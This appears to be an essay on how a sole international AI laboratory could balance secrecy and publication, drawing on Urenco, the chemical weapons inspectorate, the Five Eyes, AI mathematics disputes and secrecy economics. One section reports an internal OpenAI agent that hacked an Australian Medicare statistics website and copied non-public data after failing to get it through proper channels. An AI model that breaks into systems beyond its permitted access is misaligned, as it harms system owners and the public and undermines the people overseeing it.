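Urenco did share the sensitive work. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created it under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium at very high speed to separate out its useful form, and they can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The three governments agreed on common classification rules, and a joint committee of the three must decide unanimously on matters such as security and the transfer of the technology to other countries. Although only Britain had nuclear weapons, none of the three had to rely on another's assurances about the centrifuge project.

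The partnership still failed to keep its technology secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had only a limited clearance, yet in 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping to translate German documents on the most advanced centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led its enrichment programme, which used designs he had taken. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

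The theft did enormous harm, and Britain and West Germany had good reason to be angry about Dutch security, but Urenco's three governments kept the treaty and went on sharing the technology. Trust between members seems more likely to survive a leak to an outsider than a decision to withhold information from one member, perhaps because a leak harms all the partners.

This offers an AI laboratory limited reassurance. Shared secrets are only as safe as the most careless member keeps them, and Khan got in through a subcontractor. Pakistan also needed years and many European suppliers to turn his drawings into working machines, whereas stolen model weights would be usable without that delay.

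France and the United States use Urenco's centrifuges under later treaties, but they receive them as a "black box", so they can run the machines but are deliberately kept from learning how they work. Both countries already had nuclear industries when they agreed to this, and the United States had spent decades on centrifuge research. A country with such alternatives can accept a sealed machine, but a member of a sole AI laboratory would have promised not to have alternatives.

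### Inspection without publication

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments can check on each other without making the details public. Members declare certain kinds of chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to many of them. Companies and governments worry about protecting their trade and military secrets, respectively.

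Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW should ask only for the information it needs, and a country can mark what it hands over as confidential. The organisation may release general information about how the treaty is working, but it normally needs a country's consent to release anything about that country. It must still routinely give members the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. A separate commission settles disputes over breaches of confidentiality.

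Inspectors have practical ways to do this. In the more intrusive kinds of inspection, a country can cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers, as long as it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only whether it contains chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could similarly run a member state's secret test on a model and share the score with every member, without seeing the weights or the training method.

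Inspection works best when the inspectors know what they are looking for. Soviet chemists had developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks before the treaty existed, but members did not add them to its lists until 2019, the year after Russian agents used one against Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in England. A test for known dangers would similarly miss behaviour that only the laboratory's staff had noticed, so members would also need the staff's failure reports.

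Confidentiality can also make a disputed result harder to defend. In 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma, Syria. Leaked internal documents then showed that some people who had worked on the case disagreed. An inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality and that their views did not undermine the finding, but Russia and Syria have cited the leaks ever since. The leaks would have had less effect if the OPCW had sent its members the dissenting views with the report.

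### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, it hacked into a website where the government publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and copied public and non-public information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

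The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament that November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened next. The news took about three months to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
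| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing, so it may have known for slightly more than 29 days. It then wrote to Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Part of the delay was Australia's fault. A named contact and a deadline would have prevented most of it.

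The delay looks more like carelessness than a policy of secrecy, but it had much the same political effect. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, disclosed the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. His government set up a task force, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. Officials had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised to notify immediately in future and supported mandatory reporting.

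OpenAI's warning would have revealed nothing about how to train a model, and Australia needed it to close the hole. A sole laboratory that classified findings by their danger to the public might withhold such a warning, as it would a new training method, until a committee cleared it.

Australia also had options that a member state would lack. It owned the server, so its security staff could check OpenAI's account of events. It could pass a law or buy from another company. If a model escaped its restrictions inside a sole laboratory, a member government would have no server to examine and no other supplier.

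### Britain loses access, then regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September that year without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats a senior American official's explanation that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier.

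On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He was cautious about how long this would last, telling Bloomberg that countries relying on somebody else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

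Nobody has published the request, and accounts of it rely largely on unnamed officials. If those accounts are right, the secrecy came mainly from the developers' home government, which intervened between them and a close ally's testers. Britain would then have been able to do little except lobby. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and company executives together, an option most countries lack.

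A sole laboratory would be open to the same interference if it were on American soil or depended on American chips or contractors. The host government could overrule a director who promised to admit every member's inspectors, so the treaty would have to put the inspectors' right of access above the host's export and secrecy laws.

### What about the Five Eyes?

One objection is that governments have long cooperated in secret and seem to trust each other well enough. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, grew out of an agreement that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 and did not publish until 2010. Even Australia's prime minister reportedly first heard of it in 1973. Secrecy can also make cooperation easier. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are mostly critical of secrecy, mention Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo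 Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, where leaders could make offers in private that a hostile public might have punished.

The Five Eyes are good evidence that a few governments can keep secrets together for decades, but each member has its own intelligence agencies. It can check a partner's reports against its own intelligence, and its partners have a reason to keep it informed because it supplies information in return. In 1985 New Zealand refused to admit an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons, and the United States cut back the intelligence it shared. This hurt New Zealand, but it still had its own agency and eventually rebuilt the relationship. If a sole laboratory cut off a member state, that state would have no such fallback and little to offer in exchange for readmission.

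The Five Eyes mostly hide what they know about other countries, whereas a sole laboratory would be hiding information about itself, including how often it had lost control of a model, from governments that relied on it for their security.

The number of members is also a problem. Five countries that share a language and have fought a war together can agree on who gets a clearance, but MAGIC is supposed to be open to every nation. If a hundred governments joined, giving all of them a training method would be close to publishing it, and Hausenloy and colleagues have good reason to resist that. The Euratom rule could work for a hundred members only if it were limited to reports of failures, test scores and the laboratory's record of what it had trained, which would be far less useful to a thief than training methods. For the methods, members would probably have to accept different levels of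 access, and countries with the least access would need inspectors they trusted among those with the most.

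## Would unpublished results still count as science?

A government can accept a finding because inspectors it trusts have seen the evidence, but scientists expect to examine the evidence themselves. Publication lets them do so, and lets other people repeat the work and point out mistakes. It also establishes who gets the credit, a record journals have kept since the Royal Society in London began printing its *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Strangers can also use a published finding for purposes its author never considered. Google DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had been depositing in a public archive since 1971.

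A secret finding can still be correct. Between 1970 and 1974 James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ did not reveal this until December 1997. American academics meanwhile made the same discoveries and published them from 1976, and internet security developed from their papers. The GCHQ mathematicians had done science by any reasonable standard, but it benefited almost nobody else's work.

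The world lost only a few years because the academics needed little equipment to find the same mathematics. They could not have repeated a training run that the law reserved for one laboratory. CERN's collider is also unique, but CERN publishes its methods, and its ATLAS and CMS experiments check each other's results. If a sole AI laboratory kept its methods secret, outsiders could neither repeat its experiments nor criticise how it ran them.

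In the autumn of 2026 AI companies put other scientists in a similar position by announcing discoveries from models that outsiders could not use.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved that such a flow can blow up.

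About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. That would have cost roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra, its best released model, to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's code passed the test by Lean's small core program, which checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Mathematicians generally accept the result, and they did not have to trust OpenAI to do so. A sole laboratory could publish its mathematics in the same way.

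Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody typed in. People still have to confirm that the statement's definitions match the original problem, because Lean would accept a proof of a slightly easier statement. They also have to make sure the code does not assume something it ought to prove. These checks take much less time than reading the 166-page paper that came with the code.

Lean does not show why a proof works, and mathematicians wanted that explanation at least as much as the answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that a better understanding of the equations could improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper did not distinguish the important parts from the routine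 ones.

Lean also could not be used to settle who deserved the credit. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and made a breakthrough in mid-August. They kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts and got no answer. He also says OpenAI offered to make him an author but would not include Alpöge, who worked for a competitor.

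OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Sebastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with Buckmaster, called the allegations false and said the company recognised the priority of the pair's earlier work. Only OpenAI has the training data and usage records that might show whether it used the pair's work. A sole laboratory would have no competitors to exclude from its papers, but outsiders who suspected it of using their ideas would also need records that only the laboratory held.

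Publication had helped with an earlier dispute over credit. In August OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages on several other mathematical problems. Experts who read it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. They could not have noticed this if OpenAI had announced the results without publishing the proofs.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that a flood of claims, some true and some false, would make it harder to check results, connect them to earlier work and spot possible plagiarism, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million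 Math Mystery* reports that Terence Tao, who signed the declaration, also said AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed, although dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections "will not age well". He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already accept proofs too large for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and thousands of pages. It may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof too.

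His example is fair, but the history of that classification also shows the danger of relying on unpublished work. In the early 1980s, experts announced that it was complete, based partly on a long unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. The manuscript turned out to be incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close the gap until 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.

### The 722 manuscripts

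On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. They covered 372 groups of related results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answered one problem, OpenAI published answers to about one problem in eleven. OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant, so this is not the model's success rate, but readers could not have estimated the published share without knowing the total number of problems.

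Only about 300 of the results came with Lean proofs, so mathematicians had to read the rest. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that mathematicians found nonsensical explanations and results that other people had already proved, and that checking everything could take years. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes one who said that if he had received a certain paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". OpenAI soon withdrew or corrected several papers. It keeps the earlier versions public, which is good practice, but it left much of the checking to its readers, as a sole laboratory would if it published everything at once.

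OpenAI also withheld the model's name and its prompts. These matter little for checking a proof, but they matter for judging OpenAI's claims about the model. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, using an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Members of a sole laboratory would care more about the model's ability than about the theorems, because they would have to decide whether it was safe to build a stronger one. Thousands of correct proofs would leave them unsure how much help the model had needed.

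OpenAI had taken advice on the release from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians whose work the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton supports. In September the company had asked some of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. One member, Martin Hairer, also signed the Fields medallists' declaration. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members accepted no limits on what they say in public except obvious confidentiality requirements. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reported that it had not endorsed them. The second report fits better with the group's stated purpose of advising companies on how they release mathematics.

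More than 600 mathematicians answered AGMAI's request for comments. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the norm that authors should understand and verify their own arguments and take full responsibility for them. AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. OpenAI ran such tests anyway, and the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of about 750 mathematicians, urged colleagues to stop working with the company.

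A sole laboratory could not easily meet AGMAI's request, because nobody else could lawfully train models as strong as its own. It would have to let outside scientists use those models or accept the two-tier system that mathematicians already complain about. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of thirty-two mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the work. The laboratory could at least follow that advice.

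A few mathematical results might be too dangerous to publish in full. Tom's Hardware mentions the fear that AI could break the cryptography that protects digital systems. Much of that cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. If the laboratory found a fast way to factor them, it could prove this by publishing the factors of a number nobody else could factor, without revealing the method. Other mathematicians could then verify the claim but would learn nothing they could build on.

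### A public alternative

Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, responded to the Navier–Stokes affair in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026). He proposes that governments pay for leading AI systems that academics could use free of charge. Researchers who needed large amounts of computing would apply for it, as physicists apply for time on a telescope.

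He has four objections to leaving the best systems with a few companies. Some research uses confidential data, which needs strong protection. Scientists' prompts and drafts contain ideas that a company's model might later reproduce. Companies gain from fast, impressive results, while science also needs careful checking, explanation and credit. Companies also choose who can use the strongest models. He gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record about gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.

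Koukoulopoulos proposes a system that would give scientists an independent means of testing companies' claims. He does not propose a monopoly or want anyone to withhold stronger results. He notes that Canada has committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years and that the European Union has offered up to €10 billion towards large AI computing centres. These are general programmes, and neither government has adopted his plan. A sole laboratory could offer academics the same service, but they would then depend on that laboratory for their tools, the confidentiality of their drafts and the only possible means of checking its claims.

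### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. The results appeared in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

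Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years without publishing. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers for three years, sharing key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

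Other biologists can check the biology without Anthropic's help by looking for the same repeats and testing the proteins in their own laboratories. They cannot check whether Claude reasoned its way to the system unaided without the company's training records, and the Irish Times reports that Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. Outsiders cannot easily check Mestre's claim either, because his group's evidence is in its own files. His group may well have made the discovery first, but Anthropic published first, and scientists who hold back a finding usually lose disputes over who discovered it.

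### Measured costs of secrecy

Economists have tried to measure how restricting a finding affects later work. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Most orders concerned fields that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

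The orders fell heavily on some technical fields and hardly touched others, so Gross could compare how firms' patenting changed in each. Although the orders lasted only a few years, companies that received them shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. Secrecy also made inventions less likely to reach the market and reduced later invention that built on them. The programme did appear to keep sensitive technology out of public view. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the inventions for their military value, and demand for military technology fell after 1945.

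In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams found that a milder restriction had a lasting effect. The American company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. In 2001, Celera had data on about 1,700 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could see this data but not freely share it, and companies had to pay to use it commercially. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003.

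Williams counted the scientific papers and diagnostic tests that later involved each gene. Celera's genes had 20 to 30 per cent fewer of these than she would have expected without the restrictions, and they did not catch up after the data became free. The public project might have left the less interesting genes until last, which would exaggerate the difference. She dealt with this partly by following the same genes before and after their restrictions ended.

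Neither study measures the harm that secrecy might prevent. A sole laboratory's member states would want outsiders to build less on its training methods, but they would not want 20 to 30 per cent less work on a method for detecting deception in a model, or on a new drug candidate. Classification might reduce later research more than Celera's restrictions did, because academics could read Celera's data.

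### Review by people with clearances

A secret laboratory can have its work reviewed internally. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Each has designed warheads and reviewed the other's work. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, this review has become more important, and the laboratories' directors report to the government every year on whether the weapons would still work. The reviewers understand the subject and can see the secret data. They also have a reason to look for faults, because the two laboratories compete for money and projects.

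Outside scientists can review secret research if they have clearances. In 2006 the US government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on defence, to review research on how long the plutonium cores of its warheads would last. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had imitated decades of ageing within a few years by adding a form of plutonium that decays faster. JASON concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years, and the government published a short version of JASON's report. Anyone could read the conclusion and see which institutions were behind it, but the detailed evidence stayed secret.

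Experts with the same training and data can make the same mistake. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb that Los Alamos had designed exploded at Bikini Atoll with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the yield. The test corrected the error, but its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, seriously harming people who had no part in the test.

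Hausenloy and colleagues' idea of a network of fewer than ten laboratories could let the AI consortium's laboratories review each other's work, as Livermore and Los Alamos do. The reviewers would have to be exempt from compartmentalisation. This could replace much of the checking that publication provides and some of the correction, but it would involve far fewer people and give outsiders nothing to build on. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the head of Anthropic as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. They use the remark to warn about releasing models, but it applies equally to a closed group of reviewers, who would probably miss things too.

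### Who would take the job?

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to attract the world's best researchers through its equipment, funding, research and reputation. The equipment would attract them strongly, since nobody could lawfully do the same work elsewhere. Its reputation is less certain to, because scientists earn reputations mainly from work that other scientists can read. Recruits would also have to accept a non-compete clause and the threat of prison for disclosure.

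Researchers seem willing to accept lower pay to be able to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed young biologists who had received several job offers. Offers to the same person were about a quarter lower from employers that let their scientists publish than from those that did not. A sole laboratory could presumably pay enough to make up the difference. But in December 2016 even Apple, which could afford very high salaries and had a reputation for secrecy, announced that its AI researchers would be allowed to publish. Many people in the field thought that secrecy had been hurting its recruitment.

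Secret work can still attract scientists. Los Alamos and Livermore employ thousands of them, the NSA employs large numbers of mathematicians, and leading AI companies recruit easily although they now publish less about their training methods. People with security clearances risk prison if they disclose secrets, so the penalty in the MAGIC plan is not unusual. The plan's career restrictions are harsher. A physicist who leaves Los Alamos can teach or join a company, and can usually point to some unclassified papers. An AI researcher who left the consortium might have no papers to show and no right to work on similar projects.

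The non-compete clause would protect few secrets. The treaty would already stop former employees from training very large models elsewhere, and the non-disclosure agreement would cover what they knew. The clause would mostly stop them from working on smaller, lawful models, including on their safety. Younger researchers would lose the most, since they need published work to get their next job. The laboratory could reduce the damage by letting staff publish safety research and by keeping dated records of secret findings to release later, much as American journals did with fission papers in 1940.

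Secrecy might also drive away the people the laboratory most needs. Safety researchers who consider outside criticism essential would have a reason to refuse to join, and those who joined might be more comfortable without it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising safety research could slow it. If results were secret, outside safety researchers who borrowed the consortium's computing power would choose their problems without knowing which safeguards had already failed inside it.

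## What publication rules could combine openness and secrecy?

A laboratory that classified everything would lose outside critics and many recruits, while one that published everything would give away training methods that could undermine its monopoly. Detailed designs for public AI laboratories therefore combine openness and secrecy. The most fully developed is a 2025 blueprint for a European "CERN for AI" by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed laboratory would have competitors, so some of its rules would work differently under a monopoly.

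### Two security tiers

The Centre would divide the laboratory's work into programmes lasting five to seven years. Each new programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the leadership and independent experts. If they accepted the plan, the leadership would put the programme in a lower or an upper security tier. Lower-tier programmes would usually spread their work among universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use one in-house team, with very little outside help.

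*CERN for AI*, the Centre's 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, defined the tiers using a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. The lower tier would hold most of the research, including interpretability, at level 1 or 2, which should stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The upper tier, at level 3 or 4, would hold models that had crossed a risk threshold, along with some defensive work such as automated cybersecurity. New algorithms would need at least level 3. Governments that wanted upper-tier results would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards themselves.

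On RAND's scale, level 4 should stop most standard operations by attackers with about $10 million. Level 5 is meant to counter operations by the most capable states, with budgets of about $1 billion. A sole laboratory would be an obvious target for those states from the start. Juijn and colleagues accept that the upper tier might eventually need level 5.

The Centre wants secret programmes to be "exceptions, not the rule". Hiding information without a clear security reason would be a warning sign that could end a programme. This would be an unusual incentive, since most classified organisations punish unauthorised disclosure but rarely punish excessive secrecy. It would work only if somebody could see what a programme was hiding, so the blueprint includes whistleblower protection and two independent expert boards that report to the member countries' representatives. The laboratory would also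 publish safety assessments and disclose its models' capabilities and goals, even during training.

The Centre also warns against asking for too much detail. Public bodies often account for every small expense but never explain why they started a large programme. Members of a sole laboratory would learn more from a one-page explanation of why it started a training run than from the run's full accounts.

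The weak point is that the leadership would choose each programme's tier before the research had produced anything. Suppose an interpretability programme began in the lower tier and, two years later, one of its university partners found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. Under the 2024 rules the method would belong in the upper tier, but people at several universities would already know it. The outside reviews planned for each programme would be an opportunity to change its tier. A sole laboratory would also need a contract requiring partners to report unexpected results like this before posting anything online.

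Model weights would follow a separate rule with three stages. The laboratory would release weights to everyone while its models were fairly harmless. When open release became too dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted companies, and the fees would help pay for its programmes. Once models posed extreme security risks, it would run them itself and let customers use them remotely. The stages would depend on measured risk, so nobody would have to predict how quickly models will improve.

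A sole laboratory's strongest models would probably belong in the last stage from the start, because the ban exists to keep such models out of other hands. Licensing would give many companies copies of the weights, and any of them could lose one. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

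The laboratory would have full and partial members. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models, while partial members would pay much less and receive products and less sensitive research. Universities and businesses from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its access or its membership.

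This works in Europe because a partial member could still do its own research or buy from an American company. Under a monopoly it could do neither, so even the lowest class of member would need the laboratory's failure reports and test scores.

### Fixed delays

A laboratory could also set a release date whenever it classifies a finding. Anyone who wanted to keep the finding secret for longer would then have to request an extension. Patent offices already do something similar. Most publish applications 18 months after filing, whether or not they are interesting, and inventors plan around that date.

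American rules on government secrets set dates too, but with more exceptions. Under a 2009 executive order, an official who classifies information must name a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official cannot identify one within ten years, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an exemption applies. A 1995 order introduced the 25-year rule and gave agencies five years to prepare, but they won postponements until the end of 2006. Atomic "restricted data" has no automatic declassification date.

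A treaty could keep secrecy orders from accumulating by making each renewal harder than the last, for example by requiring a larger majority of member states. American secrecy orders on patent applications last one year, but agencies can renew them as often as they like. The number in force grew from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 6,000 in 2022.

A ten-year limit would be too long for most AI research. The right delay for a training method depends on how soon outsiders would make the same gain themselves. At the yearly rates of improvement researchers have estimated, outsiders would take from ten months (at 16x) to nearly six years (at 1.5x) to match a tenfold gain. The low rate may be the most realistic if the treaty stopped outsiders from running large experiments.

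These figures assume that outsiders find the same method or a substitute for it. If they find a method that can be combined with it, the gains multiply. For example, outsiders with their own tenfold gain who then read about the laboratory's would be a hundred times as efficient as before, and a run of 10^23 FLOP could do what used to take 10^25.

Tying publication to an event is therefore safer than tying it to a date. The laboratory could publish a training method once member states had lowered the compute threshold enough to offset the method's efficiency gain and inspectors could track the smaller runs. A government that opposed publication could block it by refusing to lower the threshold, so the treaty would still need a final deadline.

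The Centre's programmes have a natural date of this kind, because their last phase would focus on spreading the results. Breakthroughs would "typically" become open source or be licensed to companies. Since this is only an expectation, the leadership could still withhold some of them.

Security flaws need much shorter delays. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix each flaw, then publishes the details even if no fix exists. Under this threat, makers now fix the great majority in time. An AI laboratory could give itself a similar deadline to repair a weakness in a model, but some weaknesses might have no known repair after 90 days. Publishing the details would then help attackers and put pressure on engineers who already had strong reasons to hurry.

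### Publishing a result without its method

A laboratory can sometimes announce a finding without revealing how it made it. In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a sick baby. They withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. In 2015 other scientists reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Readers could not have discovered this from the original paper.

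The same thing could happen to an AI laboratory that announced a danger but withheld the evidence. Publishing only the result is safer for a proof or a drug, which outsiders can check without knowing the method.

Scientists may also reject the arrangement. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a newer version of Google DeepMind's program, without its code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not test or build on the work, and that November the company released the code for academic use. A sole laboratory might face the same protest over a finding its treaty barred it from releasing.

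### Supervised access

Outside researchers can check sensitive work under supervision. The US Census Bureau lets economists study confidential records about people and businesses this way. They must get a project approved, take a lifelong oath of confidentiality and work in a secure room. Staff check the results for private information before they leave the room. An economist who discloses a record risks up to five years in prison. The economists still publish under their own names, and another approved team can repeat the analysis.

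An AI laboratory could let visitors test its strongest models on its own computers and leave with their results, but not the weights. Black-box access, in which visitors send the model inputs and read its outputs, is enough to find many ways of making it misbehave. Most interpretability work requires white-box access, in which visitors can also examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, but this makes theft easier.

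Someone from the laboratory would have to check visitors' results for secrets, and might be tempted to remove embarrassing results too. The treaty should therefore allow removals only on a short list of grounds, such as revealing details of a training method, and let visitors appeal. Visitors would also need to choose their own tests, because otherwise the laboratory could limit them to examining behaviour it had already fixed.

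*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola, as a precedent for a joint laboratory's security, working procedures and decision-making. It considers how to protect the laboratory's research parameters, prevent leaks and respond if the work reveals a global threat. Cass-Beggs also led the earlier *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which proposed a similar laboratory.

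BSL-4 laboratories mainly restrict access to viruses, and their scientists routinely publish papers. The closest equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that strictly guarded its model weights and published most of its findings. However, biologists can't separate viruses from published findings as easily as they used to. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. Similarly, publishing a full training recipe would let anyone with enough chips build a model whose weights the laboratory had kept secret.

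High containment also gives outsiders no right to see a laboratory's records. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group on the origins of Covid-19 reported that China had still not supplied the requested information about work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan, which has a BSL-4 laboratory. If an AI laboratory copied biology's containment measures, it would also need a rule requiring it to share its incident records with every member.

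### A registry of failures

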